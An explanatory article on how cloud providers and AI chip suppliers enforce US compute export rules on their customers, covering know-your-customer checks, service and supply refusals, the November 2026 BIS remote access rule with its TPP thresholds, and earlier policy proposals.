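# Cloud providers and chip suppliers as private enforcers of AI compute rules

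## How a cloud or chip company can refuse a customer

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments, especially that of the United States, restrict who may use large amounts of it. The officials who write these rules don't deal directly with most users, so much of the enforcement falls to the firms that design the chips, build them into servers and rent them out. A private enforcer is a firm that applies such a rule to its own customers by checking, reporting or refusing them.

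Other industries have long worked this way. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud companies with airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding, and with banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments. In 2023, when the White House was preparing an executive order on AI, the blog Interconnected wrote that such customer checks would amount to "turning clouds into banks".

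### Why compute can be governed

Compute is easier to control than datasets, algorithms or trained models because chips are physical objects, while anyone who has the others can easily copy and share them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in a large data center, along with the power and cooling to run them. It is excludable because a seller can keep a chip from a particular person, which nobody can do reliably with a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count the chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, few firms make it. In 2024, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML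 of the Netherlands produced.

The size and price of the hardware also make a refusal harder to evade, because a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips can hardly gather them unnoticed. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, launched a system in 2024 that joins 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work) and 36 general-purpose processors in one liquid-cooled unit. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips at $2.8 million.

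All this gives cloud and chip companies leverage only over large users. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, pointed to AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold with superhuman accuracy but took about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4 to train. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that any given ability requires.

### From the designer to the renter

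An AI chip passes through several sales before anyone trains a model on it, and the seller can refuse the buyer at each one. Nvidia does not manufacture its own chips. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, produces the silicon, and a packaging company assembles and tests the finished part. Both have the chip designer as a customer, and either can turn it away. This is unlikely to happen to Nvidia, but it is a real possibility for a Chinese AI chip designer that wants to use a foreign foundry.

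US export rules already cover this step. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, gave foundries and packagers procedures for vetting the chips they handle. A manufacturer must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls under those controls. A further rule of November 19, 2026 left manufacturers fewer ways to rebut the presumption, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

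Nvidia often sells its chips to companies that will never use them. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026, part of its annual report, lists board makers, distributors and server manufacturers among its direct customers. Nvidia estimates there that 76% of data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia can refuse any direct buyer, but to refuse an end user, it has to find out who the end user is or make the intermediary ask.

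The server manufacturer mounts the chip in a server and sells the server, directly or through a distributor, to a compute provider, a firm that rents out compute. Some providers are hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Others are neoclouds, smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The seller can refuse to supply either kind of provider because of whom the provider serves, so a renter can lose access through a decision by a firm it has never dealt with. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds to expect no GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies.

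The last party is the renter, usually a company that wants to train or run a model without building a data center. The compute provider can refuse to serve it or cut it off later. However, some AI developers own their data centers, and some hyperscalers develop AI themselves. Because these companies don't rent from an independent provider, the only outside firms that can refuse them are hardware sellers. Heim and colleagues argued that a company in this position should not escape oversight by classifying its own compute use as internal.

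### The tools a firm can use

A **know-your-customer (KYC) check** examines who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. Compute providers already hold much of the information they need, including legal names, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers, and the IP addresses and time zones from which people log in. Customers can falsify much of this, and ownership is harder to establish than a name. For risky clients, banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the account, and Heim and colleagues thought that cloud companies might have to do the same. These inquiries are slow, but providers can make them before the customer starts using the service, when a refusal would not interrupt any work.

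Chip makers have begun to run their own know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report in The Information that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

A firm may also accept a customer and set **limits on use**, either on the amount of compute or on its purpose. Limits on amount are the easier to apply, because the provider's billing records contain nearly everything necessary:

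operations available = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of access

If a customer rents 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), a training run on those chips in that month can use at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider can set this limit in advance by restricting how many chips it rents out and for how long, or it can slow the work once usage reaches a threshold.

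A provider needs to know more to enforce limits on what customers use its computing power for. It can often tell training from inference (running a finished model), because inference needs constant internet traffic to serve users, while training mostly draws on data stored on site. But Heim and colleagues found that providers could not verify what a model is for or what data went into it without looking directly at the customer's code or data, which they normally cannot do.

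In **reporting**, a firm passes information about a customer to a government, either because the law requires it or because the firm has found or suspects a violation. For example, Interconnected proposed an automatic report on any unknown customer that suddenly starts using AI compute. The customer can keep computing unless an official acts on the report.

**Service denial** is a compute provider's refusal, suspension or ending of a customer's access. Once it has decided to act, the provider only needs to know which account to restrict. The grounds may come from a KYC check, usage records or a law enforcement agency. The provider controls both the machines and the software that assigns them, so access ends as soon as an administrator revokes it. Heim and colleagues rated closing accounts "highly feasible" and noted that the practice was already widespread among providers. In 2024, they judged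 that providers could not yet block one particular model while leaving the rest of the account running unless they could see the customer's code or data. A provider can also reduce the number of chips a customer has while it investigates. In every case, the customer loses only that provider's machines and may move its work to another provider that will accept it.

In a **supply refusal**, a chip maker or server seller refuses to sell or ship hardware to a buyer. The seller has to know who the buyer is and, if the concern is the end user, who the buyer's customers are. The effect is usually slow because the buyer's installed chips keep running, unless technical restrictions in the hardware prevent it. The buyer is affected when it wants to expand or replace old machines, though a new neocloud with no chips is affected immediately.

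Refusing to supply chips is also less precise than cutting off cloud access. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) told BIS that rented compute allows more flexible and precise control than export controls on physical chips. A cloud provider can cut off one customer without affecting the others, and can restore access if it made a mistake. A seller that refuses a neocloud withholds the chips from everyone who would have rented them.

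### Three kinds of refusal

A cloud or chip company may close an account or cancel an order because the law requires it, because it fears legal consequences, or because it is applying its own rules.

An *ordered refusal* is one that the law requires. The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote access rule of November 19, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires an overseas data center to have a US licence to supply large amounts of compute to a restricted-country company. This is a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Suppose the local subsidiary of a Shenzhen carmaker asks to rent 20,000 top-end chips from a data center operator in Malaysia to train a driving model. The operator must decline until it has a licence.

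A *precautionary refusal* is one a firm makes because the law is vague or the firm could face a penalty. Suppose a medical-imaging company in Singapore asks the same operator for a large cluster. Its founders live in Singapore, but one minority investor is a fund whose owners are hard to trace. The operator's lawyers think the company is probably not a restricted-country company. The operator refuses anyway, because the contract is small and it could lose its supply of chips if the lawyers are wrong. If the law allowed the contract, this is over-compliance, which means refusing customers a firm may lawfully serve to avoid risk.

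In a *policy refusal*, the firm enforces its own rule, which no law requires it to enforce. Suppose a cloud company's terms of service forbid customers from using its chips to identify faces in crowds. A stadium contractor does this in a place where it is legal, and the company closes its account.

The grounds for refusal determine what the customer can do next. The carmaker lacks a licence, which only the US government can grant. The imaging company might change the operator's mind with better evidence about the fund. The contractor can argue about what the terms mean or find a cloud company with different terms.

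Actual cases are harder to sort. Ten days before the remote access rule took effect, Downing reported that Nvidia was demanding that its partners keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. This demand was a policy. It limited the share of a neocloud's chips that Chinese firms rented, while the rule concerns the volume of compute. A big neocloud could therefore rent a third of its chips to Chinese firms, satisfy Nvidia and still need a licence, while a small one could rent them two thirds, stay below the legal threshold and lose its supply.

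The sellers' later condition, no Chinese renters at all, was stricter than either. It looks like precaution, mainly because of its timing, though CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter. A single decision can also be partly ordered and partly precautionary. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of a halt in shipments while Nvidia and its partners worked out how to comply with the new controls. The halt was an ordered refusal where the rule requires a licence, as it does for many shipments to those four countries. The rule exempts chips for companies with US headquarters, subject to reporting, so any halt to those shipments was precaution.

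### Many firms or one gate

Since the idea first came up, writers have disagreed about whether spreading enforcement over several firms disperses power or concentrates it, and some texts have argued both. Interconnected compared the more than 4,000 banks in the United States with the handful of clouds that matter for AI, and argued that the small number made enforcement practical. It also predicted that the added duties would make the big clouds bigger. Sastry and colleagues, who favored using compute to enforce rules on AI, listed the centralization of power among the risks.

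Whether refusals cut a customer off from compute depends largely on whether it needs only one of several firms or all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that five compute providers each have an independent one-in-five chance of refusing a customer. The probability that all five refuse is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so the customer almost certainly finds a provider, and having more providers to ask would improve its chances further. Now suppose that the customer's compute depends on four firms in succession (a foundry, a chip designer, a server maker and a compute provider), each with the same independent chance of refusing. The customer gets its compute only if all four agree, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and each additional firm that could refuse lowers that probability.

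The compute market combines the two arrangements. It has several providers side by side, but they are at the end of a supply chain with very few firms at the top. The 0.03% figure holds only if the providers decide independently. If all five buy from the same chip supplier, and the supplier sets conditions on whom they may serve, that supplier's decision determines whether the customer can buy from any of them.

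## What US law now requires of these firms

A supplier that sets conditions for its customers may be passing on its own legal duty. Until recently, US law put few such duties on firms that rent out compute. A data center in Malaysia that had bought its chips lawfully could usually rent them to a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy them. The remote access rule largely closed that route on November 19, 2026.

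The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US rules on exporting commercial goods and technology. These regulations still apply to a product after its first sale, such as when a Taiwanese server maker ships an Nvidia chip to Thailand. They also cover many chips made in foreign factories because those factories use US technology. A company can therefore break them without having an office or a customer in the United States.

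### Why renting did not count as exporting

BIS long held that a cloud company exported nothing when a foreign customer used its machines. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The customer sends data and gets results back, but the server does not move. BIS also held that no export took place when foreign users ran a program on a US server, as long as they could not download the program and did not receive its code, a software key or controlled technology.

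The opinion became important once the United States started restricting AI chips in October 2022. A second round of controls, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect in November 2023 and required sellers to have a licence to ship advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company was in a third country. For example, a Chinese carmaker's subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy 1,000 of these chips unless the seller had a licence, but it could rent them from a nearby data center.

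### Customer checks and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check their foreign customers, much as Interconnected had anticipated the year before. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify who each foreign customer was and who owned it, and to report any that trained a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

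The proposal based its identity checks on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and its training reports on one that President Biden signed in October 2023. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the proposal was not yet binding. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks.

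In Biden's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader measure, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, though data centers that won government approval in advance could have received chips more easily. The rule also put controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

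BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, but it did not repeal the text. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that the provisions were still in the regulations in January 2026. Some of them restated older BIS guidance, and companies could not tell whether those parts still applied. The remote access rule later removed most of the text.

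Along with the May 2025 announcement, BIS told chip sellers how to vet data centers. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, an earlier Wiley alert, lists some of the steps. A seller should get a written statement from the data center that the buyer may operate there and that the building can run the servers. The seller should look harder at any site with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for such servers, because a site that large could be used to train AI models for a country of concern. A server with eight Nvidia H100s, the standard AI training chip of 2023, draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would power nearly 8,000 of these chips, not counting the power needed for cooling.

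### Conditions on sales to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made it easier to get a license to sell some AI chips to customers in China and Macau. BIS had reviewed license applications for these sales under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to. It now decides case by case for chips below a certain speed and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but newer chips such as the B300 are too fast.

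To get this treatment, the seller must send BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and a list of any remote users that are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other countries or territories. If the buyer rents out compute, the seller must verify that military users and other barred parties will have no access. It must also verify that nobody will pass on model weights trained on the chips to a user not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. An independent US laboratory tests a sample of the chips before they leave the country.

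These conditions make a chip designer responsible for its customers' customers. Nvidia can collect the list of remote users from a cloud company in Shanghai, but it cannot directly see who logs in. BIS expected the change to add only about 100 licence applications a year.

The policy also favors large American chip companies. A seller's exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of its US sales of that chip, measured in total processing power. A chip with no US sales therefore has a quota of zero. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* concluded that the policy would hurt smaller manufacturers and any chip that a large company designs only for the Chinese market.

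The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. Some companies apparently thought that a subsidiary in a country like Malaysia could buy freely because BIS was no longer enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, to correct them. A spokesperson said that the November 2023 licence requirement still applied in every country (Quartz, 2026). Beijing criticized the guidance, but lawyers saw it as more of a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). The guidance dealt with buying chips and left open the question of renting them.

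In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). The bill would let BIS control remote access the way it controls the export of goods.

### The licence duty

The rule of November 19 restricts chips according to what the data center will do with them, rather than treating the rental of a chip as an export. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, ships it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know it will go into a data center that provides large amounts of compute, directly or indirectly, to restricted-country companies. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. BIS will decide on applications case by case, which is a more lenient standard than the one a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary faces when it wants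 to buy the chips.

Wiley's lawyers read the rule as narrowing BIS's 2009 opinion without fully overturning it. A data center in Virginia that buys its chips from an American seller exports nothing, so a Chinese company that rents from it appears to fall outside the rule. The 2024 KYC proposal would have covered that case because it applied to American cloud companies.

Along with the licence requirement, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers". They have to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China or the other restricted places. This inquiry is wider than the licence test, which depends only on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. For example, the operator has to find out about the Singapore imaging company's one opaque minority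 investor, though a minority stake would not normally make the company a restricted-country company.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has to administer, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) Firms that are unsure what a phrase in the rule means will be asking BIS, which did not choose the wording. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

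### What counts as knowledge

The licence duty applies only if the seller has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, of how the data center will use the chips. Under the regulations, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is the case or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

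Suppose a server maker has an order for 2,000 H100s from a neocloud in Osaka. The neocloud's website is in Japanese and English, and its customers are Japanese robotics firms. The server maker asks about future customers, gets a plausible answer and ships. If the neocloud signs a Chinese tenant a year later, the server maker probably did not have knowledge when it shipped. It probably would have had knowledge if the neocloud's sales director had mentioned a large client in Hangzhou and the server maker had not asked about it.

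BIS calls such a fact a "red flag." CM Trade Law, a blog on trade regulation, gives two examples from BIS guidance: the buyer provides no final delivery or installation address, or the data center cannot confirm that it has the infrastructure for the equipment. A company that notices a red flag should investigate and resolve it before going ahead. The guidance helps careful firms, but investigators can also use it as a list of what a firm should have noticed.

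The definition sets no percentage for "high probability," so one compliance officer may decide that a one-in-three chance of a Chinese tenant qualifies, while another may decide that the chance must be greater than one in two.

### Counting to 12 million

The rule sets the line between small and large amounts of compute at 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip power. The controls of October 2022 already multiplied a chip's speed by bit length, and the 2023 rule gave the result its present name. The formula is:

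TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips multiply shorter numbers faster but less precisely, so multiplying speed by bit length makes results at different lengths comparable. If a chip works at several lengths, the highest result counts. The figures exclude the extra speed that manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros.

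An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it runs half as fast, which gives the same TPP. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to cross it.

The B300 is Nvidia's newer chip for the largest AI clusters. It is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia rates its fastest configuration at about 15,000 trillion such operations per second.

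| Chip and bit length | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989.5 | 15,832 | 758 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B300, 8-bit | 5,000 | 40,000 | 301 |
| B300, 4-bit | 15,000 | 60,000 | 201 |

The last row applies to the B300. The rule covers totals above 12,000,000 TPP, which 200 chips would equal exactly, so it takes 201 to exceed the threshold. A slower version of the chip, for standard eight-chip servers, has a TPP of about 54,000, so it takes 223. Three racks with 72 of the faster chips each are enough to exceed the threshold.

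This is a small cluster by the standards of AI developers. If the 20,000 chips the carmaker wanted were H100s, they would be 26 times the threshold. A cluster of 758 H100s needs about one megawatt of electricity, a tenth of the level at which BIS told sellers in 2025 to examine a data center more closely.

TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental does not change it. A company that rents 758 H100s for a week rents the same TPP as one that keeps them for three years, although the second can do about 150 times as much computing. In a month, those chips can perform at most 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations at 16-bit precision.

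The European Union's AI Act instead counts the operations used to train a model, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. The 758 chips would need about five months at their theoretical peak to reach that threshold, and closer to a year at the speeds real training runs reach. The resulting duties, such as notifying the European Commission, fall on the model's developer, whereas the US rule places duties on the firms that sell and operate the hardware.

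### Linked sites and several tenants

An operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings if it runs them as one system. The rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. If the Osaka neocloud gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s there and another 400 in Tokyo, and the sites are linked, the total is 800 chips and a TPP of about 12.7 million, which requires a licence. If the sites run independently, each is well below the threshold.

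Most cloud companies connect their data centers to some degree, so many will have to decide how much connection is too much. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted-country companies from the rest. The firm also recommended that companies send BIS comments on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

It is less clear how to count several unrelated tenants. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers both to compute for "an entity" and to compute for "companies". Renting 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies would put the Osaka neocloud over the threshold if the chips are counted together but well under it if they are counted separately, so a cautious operator will combine them.

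### Changes after the sale

Many data center operators bought their chips before they knew who would rent them. The rule covers these operators because "in-country transfer" in export law includes a change in how someone uses an item, even if the item never moves. If the Osaka neocloud serves only Japanese firms for its first year and then rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, the new use is a transfer and the neocloud needs a licence. A company that had bought the servers second-hand would need one too, even if it had no part in the original export.

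An operator can also cross the threshold when an existing customer grows. A Chinese customer with 700 H100s has a TPP of about 11.1 million, so the neocloud needs no licence. If the customer asks for 60 more, the total would rise to just over 12 million, and the neocloud has to notice this before it provides the extra chips.

A seller that knows of a prohibited use cannot avoid this rule by putting the chips in a foreign-made machine. Export law usually exempts foreign products with only a small share of US content, but that exemption does not apply here.

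Data centers that already served restricted-country companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Operators that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they can keep their installed chips but may not get more. A separate provision gives certain shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

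The legal status of past rentals is disputed. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data center projects that served these companies remotely. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore worry about its rentals from before November as well as future ones.

### The exception for recommender systems

A data center needs no licence under the remote access provision to run commercial recommender systems for a company from a restricted country. These systems choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS exempted them because they do not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exception, a Chinese shopping or video app could hardly serve its foreign users from nearby data centers that use advanced chips.

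The exception depends on the purpose of the computing, which a provider usually cannot see. The same chips could rank videos in the evening and train a language model overnight. Internet traffic often lets a provider tell training from inference, but this is of limited help here because a recommender system also needs training. The provider can limit the number of chips, or it can ask the customer for a written assurance or demand technical evidence, which it then has to decide whether to believe.

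### Five more countries

Under the rule, sellers now also need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS sees too high a risk that chips sent there will be diverted to buyers who aren't allowed to have them. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

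Chips for companies that have US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files certain reports. Amazon can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian neocloud needs one even if all its customers are local hospitals. The exemption does not cover renting, so the remote access provision would still apply if Amazon provided more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company from its Malaysian site.

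BIS plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and has listed possible consequences for them, including import restrictions and tighter chip controls. It may also add foreign companies that take part in evasion to the Entity List, which would mean sellers need a licence to supply them with US goods.

A related rule could make ownership checks harder. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended the change two months later. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. If the suspension ends then, a firm will have to trace the ownership even of customers from countries that the remote access rule does not restrict.

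### The cost of a wrong guess

Many of the decisions above fall to a sales manager or a company lawyer. Suppose a Singapore reseller wants to rent 1,000 H100s from the Osaka neocloud but will not name its clients. The rule covers indirect access, so the neocloud has to judge who those clients probably are. Or suppose a startup moved its headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore last year, but its founder and most of its engineers stayed in Shenzhen. The neocloud has to decide whether the move was real. If it is unsure, it can apply for a licence, but the customer may not wait for the answer.

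Compute Law Blog puts the maximum civil penalty at $374,474 per violation, but another part of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations, allows a penalty of twice the transaction's value if that is higher. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, 758 H100s cost about $22.7 million, so one unlawful shipment could bring a penalty of about $45 million. In 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences.

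People who break the law willfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. Civil penalties generally do not require intent, so a seller that ships chips to Thailand without a required license has committed a violation even if it misread the rule in good faith. But under the remote access provision, liability depends on what the firm knew, so a firm that asked the right questions and kept a record of the answers has a defense.

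BIS can bar a company from receiving US goods, including chips, which may hurt a neocloud more than a fine would. Law firms warn their clients about this before data center construction starts. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) advised that export controls and their enforcement drive both hardware availability and the commercial success of a data center abroad.

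All these penalties are for serving a customer the firm should have refused, and export law has no matching penalty for refusing one it could lawfully have served.

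## The case for enforcement by cloud and chip companies

The remote access rule depends on companies to turn customers away on the government's behalf. Microsoft and several researchers had proposed something similar three years earlier. They started with customer checks. Arguments for also letting companies cut customers off came later, with more conditions.

### From customer checks to enforcement

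Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for advanced AI, modeled on those that banks run to stop money laundering and sanctions evasion. According to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023), the company also wanted licenses for the most capable models and for the data centers that train and run them. Officials would still have decided which models and data centers could operate, even with companies checking their customers.

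In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in September that legislation had a critical role in overseeing AI. By the autumn, Microsoft was also promising to help its customers apply what it called KY3C, for knowing one's cloud, customers and content (Technology Record, 2023). Microsoft is a hyperscaler, so it was asking for duties on its own business, but smaller rivals would have found them harder to afford.

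Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed applying the checks to customers whose total compute use reached a threshold. They suggested setting it at about the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Providers would track each large customer's total use, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would end its access.

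The provider would need to know the customer's purpose and identify its directors, anyone to whom it sublet the compute, and every person who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. The provider would report some findings to the government, such as a customer's presence on a sanctions list or a request for far more compute than the leading models needed. A customer with unclear funding might have to explain it or lose access.

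Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to the cloud because it would reduce American providers' market share and encourage China to build its own capacity. Their proposed licence requirement covered only companies on the Entity List. The 2026 rule uses much the same customer checks but requires a licence for a far larger group of customers.

Both researchers then helped write *Governing Through the Cloud*, in which Heim and colleagues gave compute providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the line in President Biden's 2023 executive order. A developer rents 60,000 H100s for 90 days and gets about a third of their peak speed:

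60,000 chips × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.34 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

A cloud provider can play four roles when a developer's training run exceeds the regulatory compute threshold. As a securer, it guards the building and the network to prevent theft of the model's weights. As a record keeper, it saves billing data that show who rented the chips and for how long. As a verifier, it confirms the developer's identity and checks the developer's claims. If the developer claims to be training several small models, the traffic between the chips should look like several separate jobs. As an enforcer, the provider withholds the chips until it sees proof that the developer notified the government.

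A provider acting as an enforcer might also slow a customer's work until an approval arrives, shut down one job, or carry out a government decision to deny a licence. Heim and colleagues mentioned fines as well. They also encouraged providers to write safety rules into their terms of service and enforce them on their own initiative, so the role includes refusing service under a provider's own policies.

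The scheme would make providers enforcers only "in some cases" and would cover only the few customers with enough compute to build or run the most advanced models. Providers would rely on information such as chip-hours and power use and would not read a customer's code or data. The government would first need new legal powers, formal rules on who may use compute at what scale, and a clear division of authority between itself and the companies. Customers would need a way to appeal, and providers would themselves face spot checks and perhaps licensing.

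Heim and colleagues also worried that a provider with close ties to an AI developer might help it hide violations, and that compliance costs might strengthen the hyperscalers. They intended their proposal to start a debate and said it was not a "comprehensive policy blueprint ready for implementation".

### Why rely on companies

Compute providers' billing records already contain information that officials would have to collect if they monitored large AI projects themselves. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that many also track power use and network traffic to keep their services running well. Even a customer that gives a false name can hardly hide from its provider how many chips it rents.

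Providers also tend to hear about large projects in advance. Egan and Heim pointed out that a customer spending tens of millions of dollars usually negotiates with a sales team, which already checks whether the customer can pay. However, the records show little about what the customer uses the chips for.

Companies can also act quickly. Egan and Heim called export controls on chips "blunt by necessity" because nobody can take a chip back once it has left the country. Suppose officials learn, ten days into a 90-day training run, that the customer is a front for a military laboratory. If the laboratory is renting the chips, the cloud provider can stop the run the same day, whereas officials would have to find chips it had bought, perhaps in a country that will not help.

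Chip makers lack this advantage, and even a fast shutdown does not help until somebody has found the violation, which may take months.

Supporters also value the companies' international reach. American cloud companies run data centers in many countries and must follow US law. Egan and Heim thought that even a domestic scheme would therefore matter worldwide. The remote access rule reaches further because it also binds foreign operators through the chips they buy.

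Foreign governments may resist. The European Union's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expected similar disputes if American providers had to report on European customers. They suggested that a provider could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based. They also warned that customers might move to countries with weaker rules if the United States acted alone.

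Finally, supporters argue that the state would not need a central body to monitor everyone's computing. Each provider serves many developers and can identify the few large users, so officials would have fewer companies to deal with. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers might report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

However, this spares the state only the daily work of watching individual customers. The state still has to write the rules, receive the reports and check that providers are doing their job. Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run their scheme, and Heim and colleagues proposed a "centralized authority" there.

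Banking gives a rough idea of how the costs of enforcement might divide between government and companies. The 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million, including funding for 350 staff, to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces KYC rules for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, nearly 180 times as much. The figures are from different years, and FinCEN is not the only agency that supervises banks, but financial institutions clearly bear most of the cost and presumably pass some of it on to their customers.

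### Why supporters call it decentralized

Under these proposals, each provider would check its own customers and keep its own records, so no single office would see all large-scale computing or decide every case. A mistaken refusal would cut the customer off from only one provider. The legal scholar Julia Black calls this kind of arrangement "decentred regulation", which *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) explains as a shift of regulation from the state to many other places.

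The arrangement also divides information among companies. A government that wanted to know what every AI developer was doing would have to ask several of them, and most would know how many chips a customer used but not what was in its model. Confidential computing, which uses features of the chip to hide a customer's data from the provider, could further limit what providers know. Heim and colleagues hoped it would let customers prove specific facts about a training run without revealing anything else.

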